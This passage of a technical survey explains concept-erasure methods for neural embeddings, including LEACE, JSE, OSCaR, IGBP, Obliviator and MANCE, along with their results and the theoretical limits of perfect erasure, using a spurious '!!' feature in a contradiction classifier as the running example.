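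They tested ten embedding models without fine-tuning them on the data. For each collection, they fitted LEACE to labels for source or language, edited the embeddings and compared the results with those from the original embeddings. The clustering tests used newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders from 21 policy areas. They measured *purity*, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. For bills and newspapers, LEACE raised the purity of clusters from MiniLM, a small embedding model, from 0.346 to 0.507. Some gains were much smaller, such as the rise from 0.273 to 0.283 for the multilingual model E5-large on orders and newspapers.

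In the retrieval tests, each text had a counterpart about the same court case or news event in another source or language. *Recall@1* is the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is the correct counterpart. Here are some of the results for court cases:

| Texts | Information removed | Embedding model | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases in German and French | Language | Multilingual E5-base | 0.178 | 0.748 |
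| Swiss cases in German and French | Language | MiniLM | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Swiss cases in French and Italian | Language | Multilingual E5-base | 0.821 | 0.979 |
| US cases from LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | Multilingual E5-base | 0.188 | 0.341 |
| US cases from LexisNexis and Oyez | Source | Multilingual E5-base | 0.575 | 0.758 |

The two rows for German and French suggest that erasure can uncover similarity between languages only where the model already represents their content similarly. The multilingual model did so for the cases, but the difference between the languages dominated the distances. Deleting one direction was enough to uncover the similarity. MiniLM, trained mainly on English, had little shared content to uncover.

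Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure damaged the embeddings for other uses. They applied erasers fitted to the policy and US court texts to unrelated tests of legal retrieval, news retrieval and sentence similarity. No legal or news retrieval score fell by 0.01 or more. This is reassuring, but the unrelated texts may vary little along the deleted direction, in which case an eraser would barely change the distances between them.

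LEACE helped most when a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the original embeddings. Across the retrieval datasets, the share of variance along the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the improvement in Recall@1. In the German and French court summaries, this component separated the two languages almost perfectly. Deleting the first principal component also helped sometimes, but it was less reliable and severely damaged the embeddings for unrelated legal retrieval. The labels that LEACE uses therefore matter even when the unwanted concept is the most prominent feature of the data.

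These tasks avoid much of the difficulty with "!!". Translated court summaries have the same content in each language, so knowing a text's language barely helps identify the case it describes. Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that the content and the unwanted concept are uncorrelated, and they acknowledge that LEACE could distort the content if the two were related. The policy texts are a somewhat harder test, since newspapers and bills may not cover the same topics equally often, but no classifier learned to predict topic from source.

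Using distances also makes the task easier. A small amount of language information left after erasure has little effect on the distance between two texts, but a refitted classifier can give that information a large weight if it predicts the label. Nobody had fine-tuned the embedding models to use source or language as a shortcut, so training did not push them to encode either one along the same direction as the content.

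LEACE did not help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a few texts. Each source's average is hard to estimate from so little data, and each additional source can add another direction to delete. Fan and colleagues also note that Huang and colleagues got mixed results in 2024 when they used LEACE to remove language information for multilingual search. They suggest that one reason may be that a short query and a long document differ in more than language, unlike two summaries of the same case.

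## Estimating the main-task and spurious subspaces together

SPLINCE uses the main-task label to decide what to keep, but it still deletes the same direction as LEACE. Joint subspace estimation (JSE) uses both labels to choose the direction to delete. Holstege and colleagues train a probe for contradiction alongside the probe for the marks, require the two to be perpendicular, and use statistical tests to decide which concept a direction belongs to.

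### Two probes at right angles

JSE fits two logistic regressions to the same embeddings. It chooses their weights and constants to minimise the sum of their losses over the training examples,

Σ [ℓ(y_sp, w_spᵀz + b_sp) + ℓ(y_mt, w_mtᵀz + b_mt)], subject to w_spᵀw_mt = 0.

When the labels are correlated, each probe can fit its own labels better by tilting towards the other concept. But the constraint keeps the probes at 90° to each other, so one can tilt towards the other's concept only if the other tilts away.

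The four texts from the tilted-probe example, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), show the effect. Tilting the probe for the marks to (0.45, 0.89) raised its margin from 1 to 1.34. The constraint then forces the contradiction probe to turn from (1, 0) to (0.89, −0.45), which lowers its margin from 1 to 0.45. The tilt therefore lowers the sum of the two margins from 2 to 1.79. JSE minimises logistic loss instead of maximising margins, but it involves a similar trade-off.

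To enforce the constraint, Holstege and colleagues replace w_mt in the contradiction probe with its component perpendicular to w_sp:

(I − w_sp w_spᵀ / (w_spᵀw_sp)) w_mt.

The contradiction probe uses only this component, whatever values the two weight vectors take during training, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can minimise the loss. The formula favours neither label, although it looks asymmetric, because it still allows every perpendicular pair of vectors and the two losses have equal weight.

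### The two loops

A concept may take up several directions, so the first v_sp can still contain main-task information. JSE deals with this by removing the main-task directions before it accepts a spurious one:

1. Fit the two probes and divide their weights by their lengths to get the directions v_sp and v_mt.
2. If v_mt passes the tests for a main-task direction, project it out of the embeddings and return to step 1. This is the inner loop.
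3. Once v_mt fails, test the latest v_sp. If it passes, add it to the spurious basis.
4. Return to the original embeddings, project out only the spurious basis found so far, and start again from step 1. This is the outer loop.
5. Once v_sp fails, stop. Project the spurious basis out of the original embeddings and refit the main-task classifier.

The inner loop temporarily removes main-task directions so that the probe for the marks cannot use them, and step 4 restores them. Swapping the loops made little difference on Waterbirds, and neither did keeping only the estimated main-task subspace instead of deleting the spurious one.

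### Deciding which concept a direction belongs to

To test a candidate spurious direction v, JSE fits a logistic regression that predicts the spurious label from the single number vᵀz. As in INLP, this regression must beat a constant guess. JSE also requires v to predict the spurious label better than it predicts the main-task label. It tests candidate main-task directions the same way, with the two labels swapped.

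Both tests compare two losses. For each validation example, let δ be the loss in predicting the spurious label from vᵀz, minus the loss it is compared with. JSE averages δ within each of the four groups and then averages the four results with equal weight. The test statistic is

t = (¼ Σ δ̄_g − Δ) / √(¹⁄₁₆ Σ s_g²/n_g),

where δ̄_g, s_g² and n_g are the mean, variance and number of examples in group g. The offset Δ is zero in the comparison with a constant guess. At the 5% level that Holstege and colleagues use, v passes if t is below about −1.64. (Their printed formulas divide by the variance, but the normal approximation requires the standard error, as above.)

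Equal weights matter because correlated labels are easy to confuse. Suppose that p = 0.9 and v encodes the marks perfectly. A regression on vᵀz predicts the marks with almost no loss, but it also predicts contradiction with 90% accuracy. Its loss for contradiction is 0.11 on aligned examples and 2.30 on conflicting ones. The simple average is only 0.33, because nine in ten examples are aligned. With equal weights, the average is 1.20, which makes it much clearer that v encodes the marks rather than contradiction.

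The weights also change how v compares with a constant guess. If v encodes only contradiction, its loss in predicting the marks is again 0.33 on a simple average. This is lower than the 0.69 of a constant guess, so v appears to encode the marks, and INLP removes it. With equal weights, v's loss is 1.20, which is higher than that of a constant guess, so v no longer appears to encode the marks.

The disadvantage is that the result depends heavily on the smallest groups. The MultiNLI validation set has 5,000 pairs, and at p = 0.9 each conflicting group contains only 250 of them. JSE deletes a direction only if both tests are significant, so noisy tests can make it stop too early and leave part of the spurious concept in place. Even so, a version with simple averages did worse on Waterbirds when the correlation was high.

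The offset Δ corrects for labels that differ in difficulty. If the marks are much easier to predict than contradiction, a direction that mostly encodes contradiction may have a lower loss for the marks than for contradiction. Holstege and colleagues suggest fitting the first pair of probes, then setting Δ to the loss of the spurious probe minus the loss of the main-task probe. If these losses are 0.05 and 0.40, Δ is −0.35, and a spurious direction's loss for the marks must be more than 0.35 below its loss for contradiction.

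They tested this on artificial data with a spurious label that was easy to detect and a main-task label that was hard to detect. With Δ = 0, accuracy dropped when the correlation between the labels reached 0.9, and their rule for setting Δ prevented the drop. But their default is Δ = 0, and they mention no other value for MultiNLI, although the spurious feature there, "!!", is surely easier to detect than a contradiction.

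### Results on artificial data

The main test uses 2,000 of the artificial 20-dimensional embeddings described earlier. The correlation between the first two coordinates, z_sp and z_mt, ranges from 0 to 0.9. This is an ordinary correlation coefficient, so 0 means no correlation, unlike p. The spurious label is 1 with probability σ(3z_sp), and the main-task label is 1 with probability σ(3z_mt). Because the labels are random, even a classifier that uses the right direction would be correct only about 84% of the time.

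Holstege and colleagues used 80% of the examples for training and the rest for validation, then tested on data without the correlation. The worst-group accuracies below are averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Correlation 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 81.95% | 81.68% | 81.44% | 80.27% |
| Standard training | 81.90% | 80.72% | 76.01% | 68.41% |
| RLACE | 81.20% | 71.38% | 55.89% | 52.31% |
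| LEACE | 81.82% | 68.55% | 54.02% | 50.97% |
| INLP | 81.72% | 61.41% | 48.59% | 47.06% |

At a correlation of 0.4, JSE beat standard training by only one percentage point, while the older removal methods did much worse than no removal. LEACE and RLACE correctly classified about 90% of the conflicting examples but only about 70% to 73% of the aligned ones, as we would expect if the spurious feature had changed sign. INLP's accuracy was below 69% in all four groups, which suggests that it removed main-task information.

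With enough data, an ordinary logistic regression would find the right spurious direction here, because the spurious label depends only on z_sp. INLP fails largely because it keeps deleting directions after that one. JSE's advantage over INLP on these data therefore probably comes more from its stopping tests than from its perpendicular probes.

To check what each edit had removed, Holstege and colleagues also used linear regression to reconstruct the main-task coordinate z_mt and the spurious coordinate z_sp from the edited embeddings. JSE preserved z_mt, while the other methods removed part of it. JSE, INLP and RLACE removed z_sp to a similar extent, but LEACE left information about it. This is consistent with the formula z_mt − 0.8z_sp, which still contains z_sp.

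JSE also did better than balanced retraining, which had a worst-group accuracy of 75.03% at a correlation of 0.8. Giving the four groups equal weight removes the correlation between the labels, but the coordinates behind them remain correlated because the labels are noisy.

These data suit JSE unusually well because each concept takes up one direction, the directions are perpendicular, and the labels are equally hard to predict. Holstege and colleagues therefore also changed the angle between the directions to 75°. JSE then did slightly worse, deleting a little of the main-task direction and leaving a little of the spurious one. It still beat the other methods, which now lost main-task information even when the coordinates were uncorrelated.

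An angle of 75° is only a mild violation of orthogonality. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and both labels are equally hard, by symmetry JSE should turn each estimated direction outwards by 7.5°. The deleted direction then has a cosine of 0.13 with the true main-task direction, and the remaining direction has the same cosine with the true spurious one. If the true directions were 45° apart, both cosines would be 0.38. The result at 75° is therefore weak evidence about strongly entangled concepts.

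When the correlation is high, a small sample contains few conflicting examples, so two perpendicular directions can fit the training data well without matching the ones that generated it. Even with 2,000 examples, the standard error of JSE's worst-group accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.42 points as the correlation increased from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Are the two subspaces perpendicular?

Fine-tuned BERT does not necessarily encode contradiction and "!!" in perpendicular subspaces. Holstege and colleagues reply that JSE can look for perpendicular parts of the subspaces that still predict the labels, even if the full subspaces are not perpendicular. If the subspaces have many dimensions, JSE should be able to find such parts.

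*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* gives this defence some support. It compared subspaces for gender and profession in BERT's [CLS] vectors. Logistic regression and LEACE found different subspaces, but probes predicted the concept from either subspace as well as from the whole embedding, so BERT seems to encode these concepts redundantly. Redundancy also makes a concept harder to remove. A probe could still recover much of the concept after the subspace that logistic regression found was deleted.

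The defence therefore explains how JSE can find informative directions, but not why deleting them would be enough. Consider again the partly entangled embedding

z = (a + βs)u + γsv.

Here u and v are perpendicular and each predicts its own label, so JSE may return this pair. If it does, it would delete v instead of d = βu + γv, leaving a + βs.

The constraint allows the solution d, paired with the clean contradiction classifier γu − βv. But v detects the marks better than d does, because d also picks up contradiction. At p = 0.9, keeping some of the marks can also lower the contradiction probe's loss. Both losses therefore push JSE away from d and towards under-removal. This would fit JSE's results on MultiNLI, where accuracy remained higher on aligned examples than on conflicting ones.

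### Perpendicular under which inner product?

The assumption has a more basic problem. Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. JSE uses the Euclidean inner product, the dot product. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ask how to make sense of cosines and projections in a language model's representation space.

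A language model predicts the next word from the dot products between a vector for the context and a vector for each possible word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why these dot products don't determine the geometry of the vectors. If we multiply all word vectors by any invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the transpose of its inverse, every predicted probability stays the same, but the angles between the word vectors can change.

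The same is true of BERT's contradiction classifier. Suppose the weights for the two concepts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding, the weights (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) give the same scores as before, but the angle between them is 127°. JSE could therefore remove different information from the two versions of the embeddings, even though linear classifiers can produce the same scores from both. LEACE avoids this because its edits of the two versions are equivalent.

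In their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park and colleagues propose a *causal inner product*, which is zero for any two concepts that are *causally separable*, meaning that either can change without the other. For example, we can add "!!" to a hypothesis without changing whether it contradicts the premise, so the concepts of "!!" and contradiction should be perpendicular under a causal inner product. Holstege and colleagues cite Park and colleagues to support their assumption. But this support depends on using the right inner product, and Park and colleagues' proposal is for models that predict words, so it does not directly provide one for a [CLS] vector with a two-label classifier.

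The dot product may still be a reasonable choice in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can make the representations of independent concepts almost perpendicular in Euclidean geometry. But contradiction and "!!" are not independent in the training data, so this argument is weakest for the concepts JSE is meant to separate.

Finding perpendicular directions is also weak evidence that a model separates concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and colleagues, extended the earlier theory to categories such as "animal" and tested it on more than 900 related concepts. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the orthogonality reported in that paper occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. High dimension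 alone can produce much of this effect, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. JSE's assumption makes sense if only rotated or uniformly scaled copies of an embedding count as equivalent, but not if we allow every invertible linear map.

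### What JSE gives up

JSE does not achieve linear guardedness. Even if it works perfectly at p = 0.9, a probe trained on the same data can predict the marks with 90% accuracy from contradiction alone. JSE is therefore unsuitable for uses such as privacy protection, where a concept must be hidden from every linear classifier. Giving up linear guardedness is sensible for a contradiction classifier, because guardedness would force the marks to count against contradiction.

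However, JSE lacks LEACE's easily checked guarantee. LEACE provably achieves guardedness on the data used to fit it, though *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* found that it leaked information on unseen data in a speech model. Users have to test JSE on balanced data, where contradiction no longer predicts the marks.

JSE also needs labels for both concepts. This adds little work if the aim is to improve one classifier, since its training data already have main-task labels. Spurious labels may be scarcer, but one can estimate the spurious subspace from a labelled subset and then refit the classifier on all the data. A general-purpose embedding is harder to clean this way, because JSE protects only the task whose labels it receives.

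### Other ways to protect task information

Orthogonal subspace correction and rectification (OSCaR) makes two concepts perpendicular without deleting either. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it to weaken gender stereotypes about occupations while keeping valid information about gender. Deleting gender from word embeddings can remove the valid information along with the stereotypes. Projecting gender out of the embeddings lowered one model's probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch" from 97% to 16%.

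OSCaR works in the plane spanned by the two concept directions. It keeps one direction fixed, rotates the other until they are perpendicular, and rotates every other vector's component in the plane by an intermediate amount. If the directions start 60° apart, the second one turns by 30°, and a vector halfway between them turns by 15°. Components outside the plane stay the same.

Dev and colleagues tested this with GloVe word embeddings and a model that predicts entailment, contradiction or neutral. "The doctor bought a bagel" should be neutral towards "The woman bought a bagel", whereas "The lady bought a bagel" should entail it and contradict "The man bought a bagel". The table gives the share of correct predictions:

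| Method | Stereotype pairs (neutral) | Valid entailments | Valid contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Projection of one direction | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| INLP | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

INLP removed the most bias but also lost the most valid information. OSCaR removed slightly more bias than the single projection and kept more valid information. For RoBERTa, Dev and colleagues edited only the first layer and then fine-tuned the whole model. In that setup, OSCaR had the highest score on the stereotype pairs, 58.8%, and scored at least 99% on both kinds of valid pair.

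A rotation would not be enough for "!!", though. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising such edits, notes that OSCaR makes the concepts perpendicular as a whole but does not remove every association between them. If the marks predict the label, a refitted contradiction classifier could still give weight to their direction.

Some recent methods protect one subspace while erasing other directions. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) takes one set of directions to erase and another to retain. It removes from the erase set everything in the span of the retain set, then projects out what is left. *OrthoEraser* (2026) similarly subtracts only the component of a sensitive direction that is perpendicular to a protected subspace. Both procedures leave the protected subspace unchanged, which is a stronger guarantee for the main task than JSE offers.

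But this guarantee makes under-removal unavoidable when the concepts overlap. In the partly entangled embedding, we would erase d = βu + γv and keep u. Making d perpendicular to u leaves only the direction v, and deleting v leaves a + βs, as before.

*Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) uses no labels for the spurious concept. It learns a small subspace using only the main-task loss, and projects it out of an image model's features during training and use. The paper argues that the loss will push the subspace away from features that the task needs, and that deleting shortcuts will improve generalisation. The first claim is plausible, but the training loss does not measure generalisation to data without the shortcut. At p = 0.9, using "!!" also lowers the training loss, so the loss could push the subspace away from the features for "!!"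 too, leaving them in the embeddings.

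## Erasing concepts that are not encoded linearly

After INLP stopped linear probes from predicting gender from word embeddings, a small non-linear network could still predict it from the same embeddings. Linear guardedness requires only that texts with and without a concept have the same average embedding, so the two groups can still differ in any other way.

### Information in a product

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. Texts with "!!" lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), texts without it lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can get a lower loss than a constant guess. But the product z₁z₂ is 1 for texts with "!!" and −1 for the others. This is an XOR (exclusive or) pattern, in which neither coordinate is informative alone but the two together determine whether a text contains "!!". A network with two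 hidden units can compute |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2 for texts with "!!" and 0 for the others.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proved that this doesn't matter for a contradiction classifier that is itself linear, if the task has only two labels. The classifier predicts a contradiction when wᵀz + b is positive. A guess at the marks based only on this prediction must repeat it, reverse it or ignore it, and each of these guesses is also a linear classifier of z. So if no linear classifier can predict the marks, the classifier's label doesn't reveal them either.

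The proof requires linear classifiers to fail even when we count only their yes-or-no answers, which is stricter than LEACE's guarantee about loss. In the XOR example, the line z₁ + z₂ = 1 separates the point (1, 1) from the other three and classifies three of the four points correctly. The predictions of a contradiction classifier that used this line would reveal something about the marks.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect erasure. If half of the texts have the marks and the best linear probe is two percentage points more accurate than chance, the share classified as contradictions can differ by at most four percentage points between texts with and without the marks.

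With more than two labels, the guarantee fails. Three are enough in the example. If the labels have the scores z₁ + z₂, −z₁ − z₂ and 1, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score, it predicts the third label exactly when the marks are absent. To test this on real embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to remove gender from BERT's [CLS] vectors of biographies. Classifiers that chose between two professions then revealed little about gender, but specially constructed classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all of it. Those labels were chosen to reveal gender, so an ordinary profession classifier may reveal less.

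Non-linear leakage is therefore a minor problem for Holstege and colleagues' test. It matters more when someone edits a middle layer, because the later layers are non-linear, or when no classifier trained on the embedding should be able to recover the concept.

### Kernels and gradients

Adding non-linear features and then erasing the concept linearly can still leave the concept recoverable. In the example, we could extend each embedding to (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂). LEACE would set the third coordinate to zero, and a linear classifier could not detect the marks from the extended embedding. But z₁ and z₂ would be unchanged, so any classifier that multiplies them could recover the marks.

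*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended embeddings with far richer features. It used *kernels*, functions that compute the dot product of two extended embeddings without listing their features. Its edits kept classifiers with the same kernel from predicting gender, but other non-linear classifiers could still predict it.

*Shielded Representations* avoids a fixed set of features by training a small network f as the probe. Its method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each embedding towards the probe's decision boundary, where f(z) = 0. Near z, the probe is approximately linear, so the shortest move to the boundary is

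z → z − f(z)∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖².

For a linear probe through the origin, IGBP's step is exactly INLP's projection. With the probe f(z) = z₁z₂, the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), and the point moves to (0.5, 0.5), while (1, −1) moves to (0.5, −0.5). The two points move in different directions. A single orthogonal projection onto a line could not do this without discarding a coordinate. The product has shrunk from ±1 to ±0.25 but kept its sign, so IGBP trains a new probe and repeats the step.

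### Matching whole distributions

Erasure can aim to give both groups the same distribution, rather than defeat one probe after another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that trains an orthogonal projection to reduce the distance between the two groups. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' average kernel features.

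The number of dimensions that LEOPARD keeps determines the trade-off between hiding the concept and preserving other information. In the XOR example, keeping only z₁ hides the marks completely, because both groups then consist of equal numbers of 1s and −1s, but it loses everything in z₂. Keeping both coordinates erases nothing. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* restates it, LEOPARD's training objective contains only the distance between the groups and a penalty that keeps the projection orthogonal. If contradiction depended on z₂, this objective would not preserve that information. A cascaded version runs LEACE first, because reducing the distance between the groups does not explicitly make their averages equal.

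In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a network to edit the embeddings. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the embedding and of the label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent. Obliviator computes the features from the edited embedding, so it would also detect traces of the concept that reappear in the product of z₁ and z₂.

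In each round, Obliviator first uses a network to reduce the embedding's HSIC with the spurious label while keeping its HSIC with the original embedding and, if available, the main-task label high. It then selects features that are informative about the original embedding and any main-task label but uncorrelated with the spurious label, and passes them to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested this on BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. Obliviator brought the accuracy of the best of several non-linear probes close to chance, while the best older methods left it 12 to 14 percentage points above. Fine-tuning sometimes helped preserve task information. For example, when Obliviator removed race without using task labels, it preserved information about whether a tweet mentions somebody much better in a fine-tuned model. However, these models were not trained on data with a deliberately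 strengthened shortcut, so the results provide little evidence about contradiction and "!!" at p = 0.9.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder edits the original embedding, and a decoder reconstructs the original from the edited embedding and the spurious label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the edited embedding doesn't have to contain it, and a penalty on HSIC reduces how much label information the encoder still stores there. On BERT embeddings of biographies, a gender probe was about 56% accurate after this edit, roughly chance, and profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't.

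### MANCE: edits that follow the data

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural embeddings lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They conjecture that an edit which stays on this surface does less damage to other concepts than an equally effective edit which leaves it. Their method, manifold-aware concept erasure (MANCE), runs for 60 rounds:

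1. Train a non-linear probe for the concept. MANCE retrains it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each embedding z, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited embeddings. Apply principal component analysis to these neighbours and keep the main directions, which approximate the manifold near z. An estimate of the manifold's dimension determines how many to keep.
3. Compute the gradient of the probe at z and project it onto these directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, then rescale the result to a unit vector û.
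4. Replace z with z − λ(ûᵀz)û. The step size λ is as large as possible without moving z by more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours, up to a maximum of 64.

The gradient identifies a line along which the concept changes, but the formula in step 4 gives the same result if û points the opposite way. A step therefore may not move the embedding towards the probe's decision boundary, whereas a step of IGBP does. At the average λ of about 29, a step also reverses and enlarges the component along û, so that 0.1 becomes −2.8. The method may work well, but "removing the concept along the manifold" does not fully explain why.

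Two variants begin with linear edits. MANCE+ runs LEACE first. MANCE++ also deletes the two directions in which the covariance matrices of the two groups differ most. In the XOR example, z₁ and z₂ have a covariance of 1 in marked texts and −1 in the others, so the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Deleting both would remove all the information in a two-dimensional embedding, but only a little in one with thousands of dimensions.

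Avitan and colleagues compared erasure methods in 119 settings, 39 with text and 80 with images. In each, they trained a new non-linear probe to measure *leakage*, the probe's accuracy on the erased concept minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. They also chose control concepts that the edit should preserve, and set a limit on how much control accuracy could fall. For a method with many rounds, they reported the round with the least leakage within that limit. They appear to have chosen the round on the test data, which favours such methods over LEACE because it produces only one result.

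### MANCE on text

The text settings combine 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts. The embeddings come from the middle layer of each model. The table gives probe accuracies averaged over the models, with a budget of five percentage points for MANCE++:

| Concept erased | Control concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance step | After MANCE++ | Change in control accuracy, MANCE++ |
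|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Preferred answer | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% | −0.4 points |
| Gender | Profession | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% | −1.4 points |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 0.0 points |

LEACE left 13 to 22 points of leakage, so these models encode a lot of the concepts non-linearly. Equalising the main covariances was enough to erase sycophancy but not gender or safety.

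Gender was the hardest to remove without damage because it is correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced it to chance in three of the 13 models with a one-point budget and in 12 with a five-point budget. Obliviator did so in none. The comparison with Obliviator is somewhat uncertain because one table in the paper shows it meeting the one-point budget in all 39 text settings, while another shows it doing so in only 13.

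MANCE also reduced the leakage left by older methods. Under the one-point budget, it lowered the average from 19.1 to 1.5 points after LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 after IGBP.

The evidence that the manifold is responsible is weaker. In a control experiment, Avitan and colleagues let the edits move in any direction and fixed λ at 29.31, MANCE++'s average. These edits left about 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the budget. But the control also removed the limit on how far each embedding could move. With λ fixed, a component of 2 leads to a move of almost 59 units, however close the neighbours are. These large moves could explain the poor result, and a fairer test would have kept the limit.

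Another weakness is that the leakage probe had only 128 hidden units and 200 training steps, while the probe that guided MANCE's edits had 512 hidden units and 800 steps. An edit that stops the larger probe from predicting the concept may only have made the concept too hard for a small, briefly trained network to learn.

MANCE is also slow. It took about eight minutes on a modern GPU in one text setting, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, and each new text requires another search for neighbours.

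### MANCE on images

For images, Avitan and colleagues used CelebA photographs embedded with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They erased each of 40 attributes, such as sex or the presence of a beard, in turn. For each erased attribute, they averaged control accuracy over the five other attributes least correlated with it, and separately over the five most correlated.

Each cell below gives the number of attributes reduced to within half a point of chance, followed by the number that the method could edit at all without exceeding the budget:

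| Method | Least correlated controls, 1-point budget | Most correlated controls, 1-point budget | Most correlated controls, 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 15 of 39 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| INLP | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Obliviator | 15 of 15 | 2 of 2 | 30 of 30 |
| MANCE | 32 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| MANCE++ | 35 of 39 | 15 of 19 | 33 of 38 |

With weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ erased most attributes with almost no side effects. With strongly correlated ones, it exceeded the one-point budget for 21 of the 40 attributes. In this harder case, INLP brought more attributes to chance (26) than MANCE++ did (15), as did MANCE without the linear edits (23), although Avitan and colleagues conclude that MANCE++ outperforms all the baselines on images too. INLP leaked more on the attributes it failed to erase, so its average leakage was 5.8 points, compared with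 0.5 for MANCE++ on the 19 attributes within its budget.

The strongly correlated controls come closest to the case of a spurious concept. But none of these models was fine-tuned on a misleading correlation, and the test images had the same correlations as the training images. Average control accuracy on such data would not show whether the erased concept had become evidence against the control, as the marks did after LEACE.

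### The limit on perfect erasure

Could a better method erase the marks completely and keep all the information about contradiction? Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derived a limit that applies to every edit, linear or not. Write z̃ for the edited embedding, I for mutual information (how many bits one variable reveals about another) and H for entropy (how many bits are needed to describe a variable). Perfect erasure means that I(z̃; y_sp) = 0. It follows that

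I(z̃; z) = I(z̃; z | y_sp) ≤ H(z | y_sp).

The equality holds because z̃ depends only on z and contains no information about the marks, so knowing whether the text has them does not change how much information z̃ contains about z. The right-hand side is the information that remains in the original embedding z once we know whether the text has the marks.

Suppose that the embedding contains only the two labels, that each label is 1 half of the time, and that they agree in 90% of texts. The marks account for one bit. Whether contradiction agrees with them adds

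−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The embedding therefore contains 1.469 bits, of which a perfect eraser can keep at most 0.469.

One edit that reaches this limit keeps only whether the labels agree. They agree in 90% of texts with the marks and in 90% of texts without them, so the edited embedding contains no information about the marks. It also contains no information about contradiction, because half of the texts with agreeing labels are contradictions, as are half of the texts with disagreeing labels. An edit can therefore keep as much information about the whole embedding as the limit allows and still be useless for the task.

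An edit designed for the task can do only slightly better. After perfect erasure, any classifier must predict contradiction equally often for texts with and without the marks, but the true rates are 90% and 10%. If it predicts contradiction for half of each group, at least 40% of its predictions are wrong, and no other rate lowers the average error. Its accuracy on data with this correlation is therefore at most 60%.

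The limit is less severe on a balanced test set, but still substantial. The best possible classifier labels every conflicting example correctly but only five in nine aligned ones, for an average accuracy of 78%. This is close to the 78.5% in the LEACE example, where the marks also became evidence against contradiction. No non-linear method that erases the marks perfectly on the correlated data can avoid this reversal.

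At p = 0.5, the conflict disappears because the embedding contains two bits, and an eraser can delete the bit about the marks while keeping the whole bit about contradiction. Giving the four groups equal weight during erasure has the same effect, as it did for LEACE.

Simai and colleagues simulated cases between these extremes. Their theory assumes that the concept is independent of the content worth keeping, so they made the concept increasingly dependent on one of three content variables. Leakage stayed at chance throughout, and the other two variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but information about the third gradually disappeared. Akbari and colleagues similarly found that Obliviator lost more sentiment information as they increased the correlation between sentiment and dialect in tweets. They attribute this to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence.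 But by the argument above, an eraser would lose task information even with unlimited data with the same correlation.

The limit can also help detect erasure that only appears perfect. In CelebA, sex and wearing lipstick have a correlation of about 0.8, the same as two balanced labels that agree 90% of the time. If a lipstick classifier starts at 90% accuracy, perfectly erasing sex should lower its accuracy by roughly 30 points, which alone would lower the average over five controls by six points. A method that seemed to erase sex completely while lowering that average by at most five points would probably have left some information that the probe doesn't detect.

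## Results on text compared with results on images

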